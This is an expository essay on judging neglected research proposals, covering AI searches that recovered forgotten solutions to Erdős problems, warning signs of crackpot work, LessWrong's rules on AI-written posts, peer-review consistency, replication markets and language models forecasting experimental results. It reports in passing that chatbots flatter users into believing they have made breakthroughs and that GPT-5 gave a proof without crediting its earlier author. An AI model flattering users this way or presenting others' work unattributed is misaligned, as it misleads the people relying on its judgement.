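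A controlled trial with 32 patients followed in 1989. Fish oil delayed the reaction to cold in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease. This is encouraging for Swanson's method, though one trial of this size can't settle the medical question.

A chain from A to C is only a hypothesis, even if both links are sound. The effect on B may be too small to matter, or A may also affect C in the opposite direction by another route. Such chains are also easy to find. If a substance has 100 known effects and each bears on 100 diseases, there are up to 10,000 chains. Researchers who later automated the search often checked whether their programs could recover Swanson's own examples, but that test doesn't measure how many of the other chains would fail.

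### Lost answers to Erdős's questions

Mathematicians have come closer to counting forgotten results. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom has been collecting on a website since 2023. "Open" on this site meant roughly that at least one mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and found none.

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney noticed a problem, listed as open on a website, that looked too easy. He asked ChatGPT about it and got a reference to a solution, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. He and Mark Sellke then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to search for solutions to every open problem on the site. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that the model found published solutions to ten of them.

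The solutions had been hard to find. One was a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Another followed from a more general theorem whose authors used different terms and mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem. A keyword search would probably have missed both.

In a larger study that December, Google DeepMind gave an AI system the 700 problems that were still open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). The system filtered its own answers, and mathematicians then judged the ones that looked promising.

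| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| Of those 13, already solved in the literature | 8 |

Fifty of the correct answers were useless because they solved a misprinted or misread version of the problem, often a trivial one. In five of the last eight cases, the system found the published solution, and in the other three it worked out a solution that people later found in the literature.

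The two searches together found earlier solutions to 18 problems on a list of about 700 (between 2 and 3 per cent). That is a minimum, since neither search can have found everything. Most of these solutions were probably minor. Feng and colleagues thought the problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". The main harm in losing track of the solutions was the time mathematicians spent looking for them again.

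### Why checking for earlier work was the hardest step

Feng and colleagues spent the most time checking whether each solution was already known and whether it answered the right question. They at one stage counted nine new solutions, but the count had fallen to five by publication, and in August 2026 Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported four. Others had the same trouble. On Christmas morning in 2025, a student announced that an AI model had solved problem 333, and a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977.

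An expert can check a proof from the proof alone, but whether it is new depends on everything ever published. The evidence for novelty is a search that found no earlier solution, which counts only to the extent that the search would have found one if it existed. Software that verifies proofs can't establish novelty. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that a formally checked proof may still be unoriginal or address the wrong problem.

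AI systems complicate this because the answer may have been in their training data. Two researchers asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory, and after several mistakes it produced an elegant proof of half the result. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, although the Pro version found the paper when someone asked it about the problem from scratch.

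AI has since moved well beyond recovering old answers in mathematics. Feng and colleagues thought that none of their five new solutions deserved its own research paper. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's famous 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's leading journals without hesitation. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances by another model. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 problems solved in 2026, and AI is credited with the key mathematics in the published solutions to 55 of them. The share rose from 14 of 34 in the first half of the year to 41 of 76 between July and September.

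Yao and colleagues also tested AI agents on 40 such problems. The best agent without internet access solved seven. The best with access solved 27, nearly always by fetching the published solution. A funder could use the same kind of search to check whether anyone has already tried a proposal.

### Is rediscovery evidence of truth?

If two people reach the same idea separately, each seems to confirm the other. Merton listed this among the benefits of multiple discovery, but noted that people have also reached errors independently.

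Perpetual motion is the best-known example. In the twelfth century the Indian mathematician Bhaskara described a wheel meant to turn forever, and in the thirteenth Villard de Honnecourt drew another in France. The idea may have travelled between them, but inventors who knew of neither have since designed similar wheels. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced it would stop examining such machines. In a typical design, weights swing outwards on one side of the wheel, where they have more leverage, so that side looks certain to keep falling. But the other side always has more weights, and the wheel gains no energy over a full turn. People keep reinventing the machine because the extra leverage is easier to see than the reason it doesn't help.

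Rediscovery is evidence for an idea only if right ideas are more likely than wrong ones to be rediscovered independently. Suppose a funder has 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are right, and that 3 of the right proposals and 99 of the wrong ones have a second, independent author. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a second author raises the chance that a proposal is right from 1 per cent to about 2.9 per cent. If the wrong proposals rest on tempting mistakes, so that 396 of them have a second author, the chance falls to about 0.75 per cent.

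Popular ideas can also be sound but not worth having. Many of Harms's applicants had the same plan to catch current models behaving incorrigibly, and their agreement showed mainly that the plan was obvious.

Agreement is much stronger evidence when people reach the same specific, unexpected result by different methods. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, using evidence as different as the jiggling of particles in water and the blue of the sky. They gave roughly the same number, which would have been very unlikely if the methods had been wrong for unrelated reasons, even though any one of them could easily have been wrong.

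The rediscoverers also have to be independent, and this is often doubtful. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) points out that half-formed ideas travel through a scientific community as gossip, so two people may be acting on the same remark without remembering it. De Vries said he learned of Mendel's paper only after finishing most of his experiments, but some historians doubt this because in 1892 a colleague had sent him an article that cited the paper. Language models are even less independent. If five of them suggest the same alignment method, they may all be repeating something from their training text, and the funder should count their agreement as little more than one opinion.

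Even when independent rediscovery is good evidence for an idea, it tends to favour ideas that a funder could reject with the least harm. If several people have already had an idea separately, someone will probably have it again soon. Rejecting an idea that would occur to only one person in a generation does much more harm, and that idea will have no second author to support it.

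## Signs in the proposal and its author

Few proposals have been independently rediscovered, so a funder usually has only the text and the author's name to judge by. Many scientists think they can spot a hopeless paper from its first page, and some have listed the signs they look for. How useful a sign is depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it appears in hopeless papers than in sound ones.

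### What one screen can do

The screen in the earlier examples passed 80 per cent of right proposals and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Suppose a reader with a good checklist also passes 80 per cent of the right ones but only 10 per cent of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 8. Of the funder's 1,000 proposals, 8 right and 99 wrong ones pass. This raises the share of right proposals from 1 per cent to 7.5 per cent, but most of those that pass are still wrong. Nobody will read the 893 rejected proposals again, and they include the other 2 right ones.

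The funder now has 107 proposals to read closely instead of 206, and has lost no more right ideas than before. Real readers seldom get better at rejecting wrong ideas without also rejecting more right ones. A reader who becomes stricter might pass 60 per cent of right proposals and 3 per cent of wrong ones. About 36 proposals would then pass, of which 6 (17 per cent) are right, but the funder would lose 4 right ideas. The better choice depends on how many proposals the funder has time to read and how much it matters to lose a right idea.

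LessWrong's moderators faced this choice in 2023, when newcomers who wanted to discuss AI began arriving in large numbers. Until then they had approved nearly anything earnest or reasonably well written, even if they thought it was bad. *LW moderation* (2023) treats the decision as a simple choice between accepting and rejecting, with downsides either way, and concludes that the right standard depends on how many new people are coming.

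### Three lists of warning signs

In the 1990s the mathematical physicist John Baez published a "crackpot index" for scoring revolutionary claims in physics. Authors start at −5 points and get 1 point for every statement widely agreed to be false, 5 for each word in capital letters, and 40 for comparing themselves to Galileo and suggesting that a modern Inquisition is after them. The highest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming to have a revolutionary theory but giving no concrete, testable predictions. The index is partly a joke, but Baez gave the most weight to a fault in the theory rather than in its author.

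*Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (Aaronson, 2008) offers a similar list for mathematics. People had asked Aaronson, a computer scientist, about a preprint that claimed a fast way to tell whether two networks have the same structure. He replied that reading all such papers would leave no time for anything else. This one "somehow" did not seem plausible enough to read, he said, whereas a 2002 paper by Manindra Agrawal and two of his students, which gave a fast test for prime numbers, had seemed plausible enough.

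Aaronson wanted to avoid elitism, so the list uses only what a reader can see in the text. Some of the signs are superficial, such as long passages of standard material or talk of deep philosophical implications. Others are quick tests of the argument. For example, if a method would also prove something known to be false, it contains an error, and the reader can reject the paper without finding the faulty line. Other signs depend on taste, such as whether the techniques seem too weak for the problem. That sign might have counted against Agrawal's paper, because its methods were surprisingly elementary.

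In a 1953 talk on what he called pathological science, the chemist Irving Langmuir described how honest scientists fool themselves. The effects they report are barely detectable and do not grow when their supposed cause gets stronger. The discoverers claim great accuracy, propose theories that conflict with experience, and meet each criticism with an improvised excuse. One of his cases was N-rays, a form of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot reported in 1903. When the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's darkened laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment depended on, Blondlot went on reporting the same measurements.

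Langmuir's point about strength is useful for experiments on AI models. If a researcher reports that a change in training makes a model slightly more honest, a reader can ask whether more of the same change makes it more honest still. But a tiny effect doesn't by itself discredit a result. In 2015 physicists detected gravitational waves by measuring a movement much smaller than a proton.

A warning sign is usually stronger evidence when it is present than when it is absent. Aaronson's simplest sign, suggested by a colleague, is that the authors did not use TeX, the typesetting program that most mathematicians use. He guessed that this catches at least 60 per cent of wrong claims of a breakthrough. Suppose it catches 60 per cent, and that 2 per cent of right papers aren't in TeX either. The odds that a paper is right then fall by a factor of 30 if it isn't in TeX, but rise by a factor of only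 2.45 (0.98 ÷ 0.40) if it is. That rise would take the probability that a paper is right from 1 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

### Signs about the idea and signs about the person

Nobody seems to have tested any of these lists on a set of claims that included right ones. Baez, Aaronson and Langmuir mostly worked from claims they already thought were wrong, so their lists don't show how often right claims have the same faults.

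Credentials are a poor guide to who is on the fringe, since some well-qualified scientists are there. The sociologists Harry Collins, Andrew Bartlett and Luis Reyes-Galindo, who studied fringe physics in the 2010s, distinguished fringe from mainstream physicists by how they work, not by whether their claims are rational or correct. Mainstream physicists balance their own judgement against what the field has settled. Those on the fringe rely almost entirely on individual judgement, so they can present theories that contradict one another without anyone feeling obliged to find out which is right.

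Collins and colleagues wanted to help policymakers decide whom to listen to, and a rule that is usually right is good enough for that. A funder looking for the rare exception needs more, because a description of how a group works can't distinguish between its members.

Signs about the author are also less reliable when every proposal in the funder's pool has been ignored. Complaints of unfair treatment may be a good warning sign among papers in general, but an author who has waited years for a reply may well be bitter whether or not the idea is right. Huber and colleagues found that a famous name sways reviewers too, but it may not make their judgements more accurate.

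Three signs about the idea seem more promising: a specific prediction, engagement with earlier work, and a stated criterion for failure. For example, an author might predict that a certain kind of training will halve how often a model hides its mistakes on a named test, explain why earlier attempts fell short, and say what result would show the idea doesn't work. A reader can check each of these without knowing who the author is.

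Some indirect evidence about drawing on earlier work comes from a 2013 study of 17.9 million papers. Brian Uzzi and colleagues found that the most-cited papers tended to combine mostly conventional sources with a few unusual ones. They measured citations, so the study can't show that these papers were right.

A LessWrong moderator's draft in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* describes faults that are specific to alignment proposals. One is to propose an AI that does nothing, which the moderator compares to "a very expensive rock". Such an AI would be safe, but other people would still build AIs that act. Another common fault is to name something helpful that the AI should do without explaining how to ensure that it does. The moderator objected in 2023 that nobody knew how to point an AI at any goal at all. Today's models follow ordinary instructions much better, so a reader should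 now ask whether the proposal would still work when a model has a reason to disobey, or when nobody can check the result.

### An unknown author with a checkable proof

Most signs about the author would have counted against Yitang Zhang. In 2013 he was in his late fifties and a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire. He had published very little, and after his doctorate he had worked for a time at a sandwich shop. That April he sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie less than 70 million apart. Mathematicians had long suspected that infinitely many pairs differ by only 2, but nobody had proved that infinitely many lie within any fixed distance of each other. The journal accepted the paper about five weeks later.

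The text itself had much better signs. Zhang stated one precise theorem. He started from a method by Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım that had narrowly failed to prove it, and showed how to get past the point where the method stopped. Specialists could see within a few pages that he knew the problem, which was reason enough to read the rest.

When specialists can check a proof line by line, the author's record is almost irrelevant. As an invented example, suppose that only one in 1,000 claimed proofs from unknown authors is right, and that careful checking passes every correct proof and one faulty proof in 10,000. A proof that passes then has odds of about 10:1 in its favour. Passing the check has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, and no sign about the author comes close to that. A famous author's proof still needs checking. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, one of the most honoured mathematicians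 of his time, announced a short proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and specialists did not accept it.

Like Zhang's paper, some alignment proposals contain a theorem others can check or an experiment they can repeat. A conceptual argument about what future systems will want has no comparable test, so readers must rely much more on signs in the proposal and its author. An unknown author who wants a fair hearing should therefore look for a part of the idea a stranger could check in an afternoon.

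### Polished writing and what it used to show

Good academic prose once took effort and some command of the subject, so reviewers could treat it as weak evidence of careful work. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still holds. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 in three repositories covering the natural sciences, social sciences and several other fields. To detect AI help, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its word choices with those in the originals, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts.

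After authors began using language models, their output rose by 36 to 60 per cent compared with similar authors who did not, depending on the repository. The increase was largest, up to 89 per cent, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom had probably found it hard to write in English. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* reports an estimate by Mathijs de Vaan, who co-wrote the study, that the share of papers with AI-generated writing in one repository rose from zero to around 30 per cent by 2024.

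Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of writing with a standard formula based on sentence and word length, and measured quality by whether a journal or conference had published the preprint by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, with reviewers' scores as the measure of quality.

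Promotional language followed the same pattern. In papers written without AI, it was associated with a higher chance of publication, which is evidence against treating boasting as a reliable sign of bad work. Authors with strong results may have more to boast about, or boasting may impress reviewers.

The reversal doesn't prove that the AI-assisted research was worse. Reviewers may recognise and dislike machine-written prose, and so mark down the papers where it is most obvious, whatever the quality of the research. The detector also tends to miss papers whose authors heavily edited the model's text, so the ones it finds may come from less careful users. And the data end before much better models arrived. Still, a funder who gave credit for fluent, complex prose should stop doing so.

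Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its writing will rely more on the author's reputation and institution. Researchers who write in a second language would then lose much of what they have gained from language models. Reviewers would also go back to signs about the person, which are harder to fake but have little to do with whether a particular idea is right.

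| Sign | What tests have found | How language models affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific prediction | No test on proposals with known outcomes | Easy to write, but a reader can still check it |
| Contact with earlier work | Highly cited papers build mostly on conventional sources | References are cheap, so a reader must check that they support the text |
| Stated way to fail | No test found | Easy to write; carrying out the test still takes work |
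| Complex prose | Went with publication in papers written without AI, and against it in AI-assisted ones | Costs almost nothing |
| Promotional tone | Same reversal as for complex prose | Easy to add or remove |
| Well-known author | Sways reviewers strongly; accuracy untested | Hard to fake |
| Grievance | No test found | Easy to remove |

References now take less effort to produce too. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models cited more books and more recent, less-cited papers. The models may be helping people find relevant work, which would be good for neglected ideas, but the study did not check whether the citations were appropriate.

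### Breakthroughs made with a chatbot

In 2025, many people became convinced they had made a major discovery while talking with a chatbot. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025) explains how this happens. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like encouragement. The models are also very good at inferring from small clues what a user wants. A user who writes like a serious researcher on the verge of a discovery will therefore get replies that fit that story, whether or not the idea is good.

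Asking a chatbot to be "brutally honest" may not help, because it may then criticise everything, which would make its verdict as uninformative as the one on Harms's rock. But the post goes too far when it calls AI value judgements "pretty much fake". Claude's second opinions on Harms's grant applications were somewhat informative, though Claude had not spent weeks developing those ideas with their authors.

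*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) lists some typical features of cases where people think they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. The conversation was long, or the chatbot remembered earlier ones. The theory's author has no peer-reviewed work in the area. The theory combines several fields, invents new terms and uses words such as "recursive", "quantum" or "emergent". The chatbot may have praised the author as well as the idea. Experts have not replied.

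The post then recommends three steps:

1. Show the idea to a different model with no memory of the user, without revealing whose it is, and decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. If the answer is critical, don't take it back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away.
2. State a specific hypothesis that could turn out to be false, register in advance what it predicts, and run the experiment.
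3. If the idea survives, write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the evidence and politely ask for feedback.

In the comments, Charlie Steiner objected to the second step because scientists also make observations, build instruments and explain existing results, often without running an experiment of their own. Steiner would rather ask whether authors know the state of the art in their field and have done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax agreed with most of this, but feared that people who had been fooled would use any exception to excuse themselves. Another commenter pointed out that a finding can be correct and new and still interest nobody.

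Another reader recognised their own project in the list and felt crushed, but kept working on it because the AI seemed only to have helped organise their reasoning. They also warned that the list could discourage people with sensible ideas. The risk is real because newcomers who work across several fields and get no replies fit much of the description, as would some of the neglected authors in earlier cases.

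The post does not treat the use of AI as a reason to dismiss an idea, and this caution matters more now that AI models have solved well-known open problems in mathematics. A claimed breakthrough made with a chatbot is weaker evidence of a mistake than it was in 2025, at least if the result is a proof that others can check. It is still a warning sign if the result is a sweeping theory and the only support for it comes from the chatbot that helped write it.

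### What LessWrong turns away

In November 2025, SocArXiv, a repository for social science papers, stopped accepting most new papers about AI models for about three months to relieve its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). Turning away a whole topic saves a lot of reading, but it doesn't separate the right ideas within that topic from the wrong ones.

LessWrong's moderators review every newcomer's first submission. *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023) lists their standard reasons for rejection, which include introductory material about AI, failure to address earlier discussion, muddled reasoning and an opening that does not make the main point clear. Nearly all the reasons concern the text, not the author. But moderators have little time for each post, so they can reject a good idea because its introduction is confusing.

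In July 2025 Raemon, a moderator, reported in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about discovering some emergent, recursive process while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table suggested an average closer to 8 a day for the previous month, up from less than 1. Raemon also estimated that the moderators processed about 30 new users each morning, sometimes 60, and rejected more than half, perhaps more than three quarters, for low-quality AI writing. These figures are rough impressions and partly conflict.

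Such beliefs may also be less common than the numbers suggest. When a reader asked several chatbots where to post this sort of writing, every one suggested LessWrong. The chatbots were in effect sending many wrong ideas to the site, which lowers the share of newcomers' posts that are good even if the number of good ones stays the same.

LessWrong tightened its rules on AI writing in stages. Under *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), first-time authors could not submit AI-written text. Established users could submit it if they added significant value, vouched for everything, spent at least a minute on every 50 words, and avoided typical AI-assistant style. In practice, the style requirement amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced unevenly.

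LessWrong's 2026 rules, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, require authors to put AI output in labelled blocks. This includes text that a model wrote, even if a person later edited it, and text that a person wrote but a model substantially revised. Light editing, code and research help do not need a label. Software automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, including those by established users, and the moderators planned to lower the threshold. New users' posts are still unlikely to be approved if they consist mainly of labelled AI text.

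The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. If someone asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author should have an answer, and should not realize on rereading that they never believed it. One commenter added that writing something yourself proves you put in some work, and that AI removes most of this proof.

Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher on the inner workings of AI models, objected that the rules seemed to cover several of his widely read posts. He dictates a draft, has a model turn it into prose, and edits the result. Moderators replied that his posts were fine and all four he had linked scored zero on their detector. But they did not want to leave the decision to authors, because even respected users often misjudged how much a model had changed their meaning.

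Nobody has published how often such a detector rejects a right idea. If it flagged 70 per cent of the wrong proposals in the funder's pool and 30 per cent of the right ones, rejecting everything flagged would leave 7 right proposals and 297 wrong ones, or 2.3 per cent right. That is much worse than the checklist, which left 8 right and 99 wrong. The detector's advantage is that it takes no reading time. It would do more harm in a pool where many of the best authors write in a second language and use AI to help.

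The old signs may also be fading. About eight months after the first report, Raemon wrote that posts about awakened chatbots had become much rarer, and that more submissions described months of machine-learning experiments done with a chatbot. The people submitting them often admitted to having no expertise but seemed to have made a reasonable effort to check the work. These posts sounded plausible at a glance but usually did not explain why the experiment should be interesting, and the moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were genuine. A funder who receives one can ask the author for the code and a prediction about a case the author has not tried, then run the code on that case.

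## How well reviewers, markets and language models predict success

Reviewers judge proposals using not only a list of signs but also experience they can't easily put into words. Traders weigh what others are willing to bet, and a language model may pick up patterns that nobody has written down. Researchers have tested all three by comparing their early judgements with what happened later. Most of these studies measure success by citations, replication or benchmark scores, because researchers can't look up whether an idea was right.

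### Rejected papers that became famous

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts that authors had sent to three leading medical journals about ten years earlier. Those journals published 62, other journals published 757, and the remaining 189 disappeared or changed radically. Manuscripts that reviewers had liked usually got more citations. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

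This result doesn't show that the editors were worse than chance at spotting exceptional papers. The three journals took only about 8 per cent of the papers that eventually appeared, so editors choosing at random would have picked about one of the top 14 on average, and none about a third of the time. Some of the 14 may also have suited a specialist journal better. But the result gives no sign that the editors were better than chance either, even though a famous journal brings its papers extra citations, which should have made the editors' choices look better.

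Reviewers and editors judge average papers more accurately than exceptional ones. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* finds that rejected manuscripts got 40.3 per cent as many citations as the median paper in the journals that later published them. In *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, which covers one journal of social simulation, manuscripts that the journal rejected and other journals published averaged about 14 citations, compared with 34 for the journal's own articles.

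Editors at *Science* reject roughly 80 per cent of submissions before any reviewer sees them, according to CORDIS's *The truth about getting published in science*.

### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two independent committees. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26 per cent) in 2014 and on 203 of 882 (23 per cent) in 2021. If the 2014 committees had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 64. They therefore had some common standard, but in both years each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

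Huang estimates from public review scores that two committees would disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of papers at ICLR, a similar conference, with no clear trend between 2017 and 2025. The method somewhat understated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), by the 2021 organisers, concludes that decisions would become more arbitrary if NeurIPS accepted fewer papers. This suggests that a funder looking for 10 good proposals in 1,000 would make more arbitrary decisions than NeurIPS, which accepted about a quarter of the papers in these experiments.

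Agreement between committees doesn't show that either was right, so Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, checked how often the 2014 papers were later cited. Reviewers' scores were unrelated to citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with better scores did get more citations. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) gives the two correlations as 0.051 and 0.22, and notes that the first is probably low partly because accepted papers all had similar scores. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

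*APRES* (2026) compares pairs of language models with the NeurIPS figures for human committees and finds that the models agree with one another more. But this agreement doesn't show that their judgments are accurate, since models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes.

### Grant scores and novel proposals

A grant panel judges work that hasn't happened yet, which is closer to the funder's task. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) took 137,215 grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health and compared their review scores with the papers and patents that followed. Among applicants with similar records, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 points on a 100-point ranking) went with 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer patents. The scores therefore helped predict success beyond what the applicants' records already showed.

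Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the better-scored grants and found that scores explained only about 1 per cent of the differences in output. The two findings are compatible, because better scores go with better results over thousands of grants, but the difference is too small to help much in predicting which of two grants will do better.

Li and Agha also found that the panels were good at identifying future hits but showed no sign of screening out work that few people would cite. This looks like the opposite of the NeurIPS result, but Li and Agha could study only funded grants, and the panels had already rejected most of the weak applications.

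About 1 per cent of the funded grants had scores so poor that officials must have made an exception for them. Among these, grants with worse scores got more citations. The officials seem to have had good reasons for overruling the panels, though the data can't show how many good applications they left rejected.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a grant competition at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers, who did not know who had written them. To measure novelty, they counted how many pairs of each proposal's standard keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature.

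A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but a lot lowered it. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because experts see more of the problems. On a 10-point scale, the evaluators closest to a proposal's field scored it 1.1 points lower than the most distant evaluators did.

Averaging the scores of more reviewers cancels out errors that differ from one reviewer to the next, but it doesn't remove a dislike of novelty that they all share. That dislike may be justified. Boudreau and colleagues never observed how good the proposals were, so they could not rule out that very novel ones turn out worse. The citation advantage that Wang and colleagues found for novel papers doesn't settle this, because it covers only work that was carried out and published.

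### Betting on replications

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60 per cent. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) had psychologists trade on whether 41 published findings would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments.

If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction that a finding would replicate, the markets were right about 29 of the 41 findings, or 71 per cent. The traders' answers to a survey beforehand were right 58 per cent of the time. Only 16 findings replicated, so predicting that every one would fail would have been right 61 per cent of the time, just four findings fewer than the markets.

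Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) got a firmer result by pooling four projects, including Dreber's, which covered 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences. About half replicated. The markets were right 73 per cent of the time and the surveys 71 per cent, so most of the information seems to come from asking many informed people, whether or not they trade in a market.

Dreber and colleagues also used the market prices to estimate how likely each hypothesis was to be true before anyone tested it. The median was 9 per cent. This estimate depends on several assumptions, but it is one of the few attempts to measure a base rate for ideas rather than papers. Researchers had thought these hypotheses worth testing and journals had published them, so the figure for ignored proposals may well be lower.

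A market needs an event that settles the bet. In these projects, other teams had already agreed to repeat the experiments. A funder could set up a similar market for alignment methods that somebody is about to test, but a market can't pay traders for correct views about systems that don't exist yet. Traders also learn nothing from betting on a proposal that nobody tests. They have to read the proposals too, and a thousand obscure ones would probably attract few traders each.

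### Can a language model pick the better method?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) studies a question closer to alignment research, namely which of two methods will do better in experiments, given a goal and a description of each method. For example, the methods might be two ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules, and the winner is the one that succeeds more often on most of the benchmarks.

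The researchers collected pairs of methods from conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and had people check the 1,585 pairs in the test set. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 older pairs, each labelled with the method that performed better. Each test pair included at least one method published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended. The system could also search for earlier papers.

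The fine-tuned system picked the winner in 77 per cent of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 without this training scored about 52 per cent, and other leading models of the time scored about the same. Fine-tuning the model on its own explanations didn't help (48 per cent), probably because most of them were poor.

Wen and colleagues are too harsh in describing the untuned models as no better than random guessing, because of how they scored the answers. They asked about each pair of methods twice, swapping the order, and marked the model wrong if its two answers disagreed. A model that chose at random every time would therefore score 25 per cent, not 50. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 pairs consistently and gets 52 of those right. It scores 52 per cent, but it is right on 65 per cent of the pairs it answers consistently.

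For comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs, with five researchers assigned to each pair. The topics included alignment, but only techniques that benchmarks can measure. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), while the system was right on 29 (64.4 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. It is clearer that the experts were poor judges, because their majority vote was no better than guessing, even though individual experts agreed with it 75 per cent of the time, about as often as conference reviewers agree.

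The system also had some biases. Wen and colleagues used a language model to suggest 289 features that might mislead the system, such as a preference for specialised methods. The system was right 81 per cent of the time on average when a feature pointed to the winner, compared with 69 per cent when the feature pointed to the loser. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing method made little difference, so the system was less swayed by prestige than Huber and colleagues' reviewers were.

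A second team got similar results with a much smaller model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. The small model was right 77.1 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. The paper gives the small model's score before fine-tuning as 30 per cent in its summary and 20 per cent in its text. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so both figures suggest that inconsistent or unusable answers count as wrong here too.

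Mule and colleagues took their training and test methods from the same years, so their main test is not strictly a forecast. They report that the skill also carried over to newer papers outside language research and to an independent set of pairs from Wen's team. More capable models have appeared since both studies and may need less training to do as well.

### Ideas that look better on paper

Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang (2025) tested how much opinions of a research idea change once someone has carried it out. An earlier study by Si's team had found that reviewers rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from experts. In the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from either an expert or a language model. They typically spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Other researchers then scored the papers without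 knowing where the ideas came from.

Scores for the language model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas, and the model's original advantage vanished. Reviewers had apparently given credit for qualities that didn't matter once somebody ran the experiment. The second scores were still opinions, but the reviewers could now see results.

Wen's team used 35 of these ideas for its hardest test because they were unpublished and no model could have seen the outcomes. Excluding ties, the system correctly predicted whether the idea would beat the standard method in 21 of 33 cases (63.6 per cent). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 47 to 78 per cent. The paper doesn't report how often the standard method won. If it won 21 times, always predicting a win for it would have been just as accurate.

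### Forecasting what will be popular

Other models predict attention instead of experimental results. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) used only the title, abstract and date of papers from early 2021 to predict how many citations they would get in five years. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with the real one. However, the language model used to represent the abstracts was newer than the papers, so it may have learned something about which topics had done well.

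An author's record also predicts attention. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,386 new papers and found that those with an author on its list of established researchers were twice as likely to reach the top tenth for early citations. This could help someone decide what to read first, but famous names attract citations regardless of the paper's quality, and most authors in the funder's pool have no such record.

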